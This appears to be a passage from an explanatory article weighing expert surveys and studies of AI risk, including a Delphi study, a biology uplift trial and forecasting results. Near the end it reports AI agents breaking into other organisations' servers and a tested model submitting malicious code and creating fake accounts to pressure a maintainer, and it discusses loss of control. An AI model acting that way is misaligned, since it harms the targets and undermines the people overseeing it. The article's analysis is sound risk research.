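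When asked what one thing most worried them about AI, respondents most often named malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% named existential risk. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, while 9% saw more risks than benefits.

O'Donovan and colleagues consider this a corrective to talk of extinction. It shows that extinction does not dominate researchers' thinking, but it does not contradict the AI Impacts result, because a person can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here.

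The 3.4% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Another 4.0% worried about keeping AI under control or aligned with human values, a concern that overlaps with existential risk. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, accepts that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story". Combined, the two categories would total at most 7.4% and rank fourth.

Both surveys had low response rates, so both teams have reason to be cautious about their samples. AI Impacts reports a response rate of 15% for its own survey and 4% for UCL's, but UCL puts its own rate at 7.6%. UCL's figure counts everyone who started the survey (7,595 of 99,516), while AI Impacts seems to have counted only the responses that UCL analyzed.

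The UCL answers also predate the latest models by more than two years. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI. A small chance of disaster can be reason enough to want a slowdown, so this does not necessarily mean the researchers now expect disaster.

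### A 10% chance of catastrophe

The most alarming recent assessment is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Westerman and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds in late 2025 with 272 experts, who rated 24 kinds of risk. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if organizations and governments took no new measures. The five they judged most severe were dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information.

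Five risks stayed above 10% even with cost-effective precautions. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) quotes Neil Thompson, one of the study's leaders, as saying that the nuclear power and aviation industries would consider such risks intolerable.

"Catastrophic" here can mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or a harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage, which is less than 0.1% of annual world output. A 10% chance of losing that much to AI-assisted cyberattacks in five years is serious, but it is a different claim from a 10% chance of a million deaths, and the headline figure does not separate them.

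The answer format may also have raised the numbers. Experts divided their probability among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, so an expert who had no idea and spread it evenly would put 20% on catastrophe. This could help explain why all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content, came out above 5% even with precautions. The published figures are also means, which a few very worried experts can pull well above the median.

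Readers also can't combine the risks into one overall probability, because the categories overlap. A single cyberattack could count under weapons, dangerous capabilities and competition. MIT Sloan warns against combining the risks for this reason. If each of the 18 had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸), but only if the risks were independent.

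Many of the experts also helped write the paper, and people who study AI risk are probably more worried than other AI researchers. The study is still useful for comparing risks, because a general tendency to give high estimates would affect all 24 risks. By 2030 researchers should be able to check the predicted deaths and financial losses, though probably not the predicted harm to democracy.

### Harms that researchers have tested

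Biological weapons offer one of the few direct tests so far. In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help people with little training make such weapons. That summer, Hong and colleagues ran a randomized trial, published as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest had only the internet.

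AI made no significant difference. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Any prediction that AI would enable novices to do a virologist's work by mid-2025 was wrong.

But with so few successes, the trial would have missed a true doubling of the success rate more than two-thirds of the time. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells (69% against 55%), though that difference could be due to chance. Models have also improved a great deal since. The result is evidence against the more dramatic claims about 2025 models, but it does not show that Anthropic's precaution was a mistake.

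Incidents in 2026 suggest that expert assessments have understated the danger. A group of OpenAI's agents broke into servers at Hugging Face, and in June another breached an Australian government portal for health insurance data. In a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

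Assessors had foreseen this kind of behavior. The International AI Safety Report had covered loss of control since its first version, and the UCL and Delphi studies both had categories for it. The timing seems to have surprised more people than the behavior itself. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control in a way that left people no clear means of regaining it. That claim remains defensible, because people regained control each time, but a reader could easily have concluded from it that agents would not be breaking into other organizations' computers by summer. The Delphi experts did not put AI pursuing its own goals among their five most severe risks.

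IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a 2026 survey of people who work in national security, closed before these incidents. Its lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, is sure the incidents would have affected the answers. Many respondents had already revised their predictions in the preceding months.

However, the incidents did little harm. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the portal breach minor, and the UK institute found that its test had harmed nobody. The incidents are good evidence that companies can't yet keep their agents within set limits, but weak evidence about extinction, because people could stop these agents within days.

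### From capability to danger

Experts who underestimated AI's abilities did not necessarily underestimate its dangers. Suppose an expert gives a 20% chance that AI will acquire some dangerous ability by 2030, and a 10% chance of disaster by then if it does. Her estimate of the risk is 2%. If the ability arrives in 2026, the 20% becomes 100%, and the risk rises to 10% if she was right about the chance of disaster given the ability. But if new evidence cuts that chance to 2%, the risk is still 2%, even though she badly underestimated how soon the ability would arrive.

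The argument also holds only if the abilities that arrived early are the ones that matter for risk. An AI that can prove theorems can't necessarily hide from its operators for months, although both abilities may come from the same general improvement.

Faster progress matters less to an estimate with no deadline, and the AI Impacts question about extinction had none. Between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, while the median estimate of the chance of extinction stayed at 5%. The respondents may have been inconsistent, or may have thought the danger depends on what AI eventually becomes and not on when. Faster progress would still raise the risk if it left less time to make AI safe, which is plausible but a further assumption.

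For AI to cause harm, defenses must also fail to keep up, and the same models that find weaknesses in software can help people repair them. AI also has to reach the places where it could do damage. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output by now, even though AI's abilities far exceeded their forecasts.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists in biology and biosecurity for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of them expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but a model had already done so by April 2025. By their own reasoning, the current risk was therefore five times their 0.3% estimate.

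The trial with novices tested part of that reasoning. It ran a few months after AI had passed the virology test, and novices who used AI were no more likely to finish the work than those who didn't. The specialists may therefore have expected the capability too late and assumed too readily that it would matter. The trial doesn't settle this, because a trained biologist might gain more from the same help.

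In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the experts did, and they also gave a much lower chance of extinction from AI by 2100 (0.38%, compared with 3% among the AI experts). The institute found no clear relationship between individual participants' accuracy on the early questions and their concern about the long run, even though the group results seem to support the more worried experts. A better test would be to ask forecasters to name an AI ability, the date they expect it, and the harm they expect within a few years of its arrival. Researchers could then score the date and the harm separately, as climate scientists do when they correct a projection for the emissions that actually occurred.
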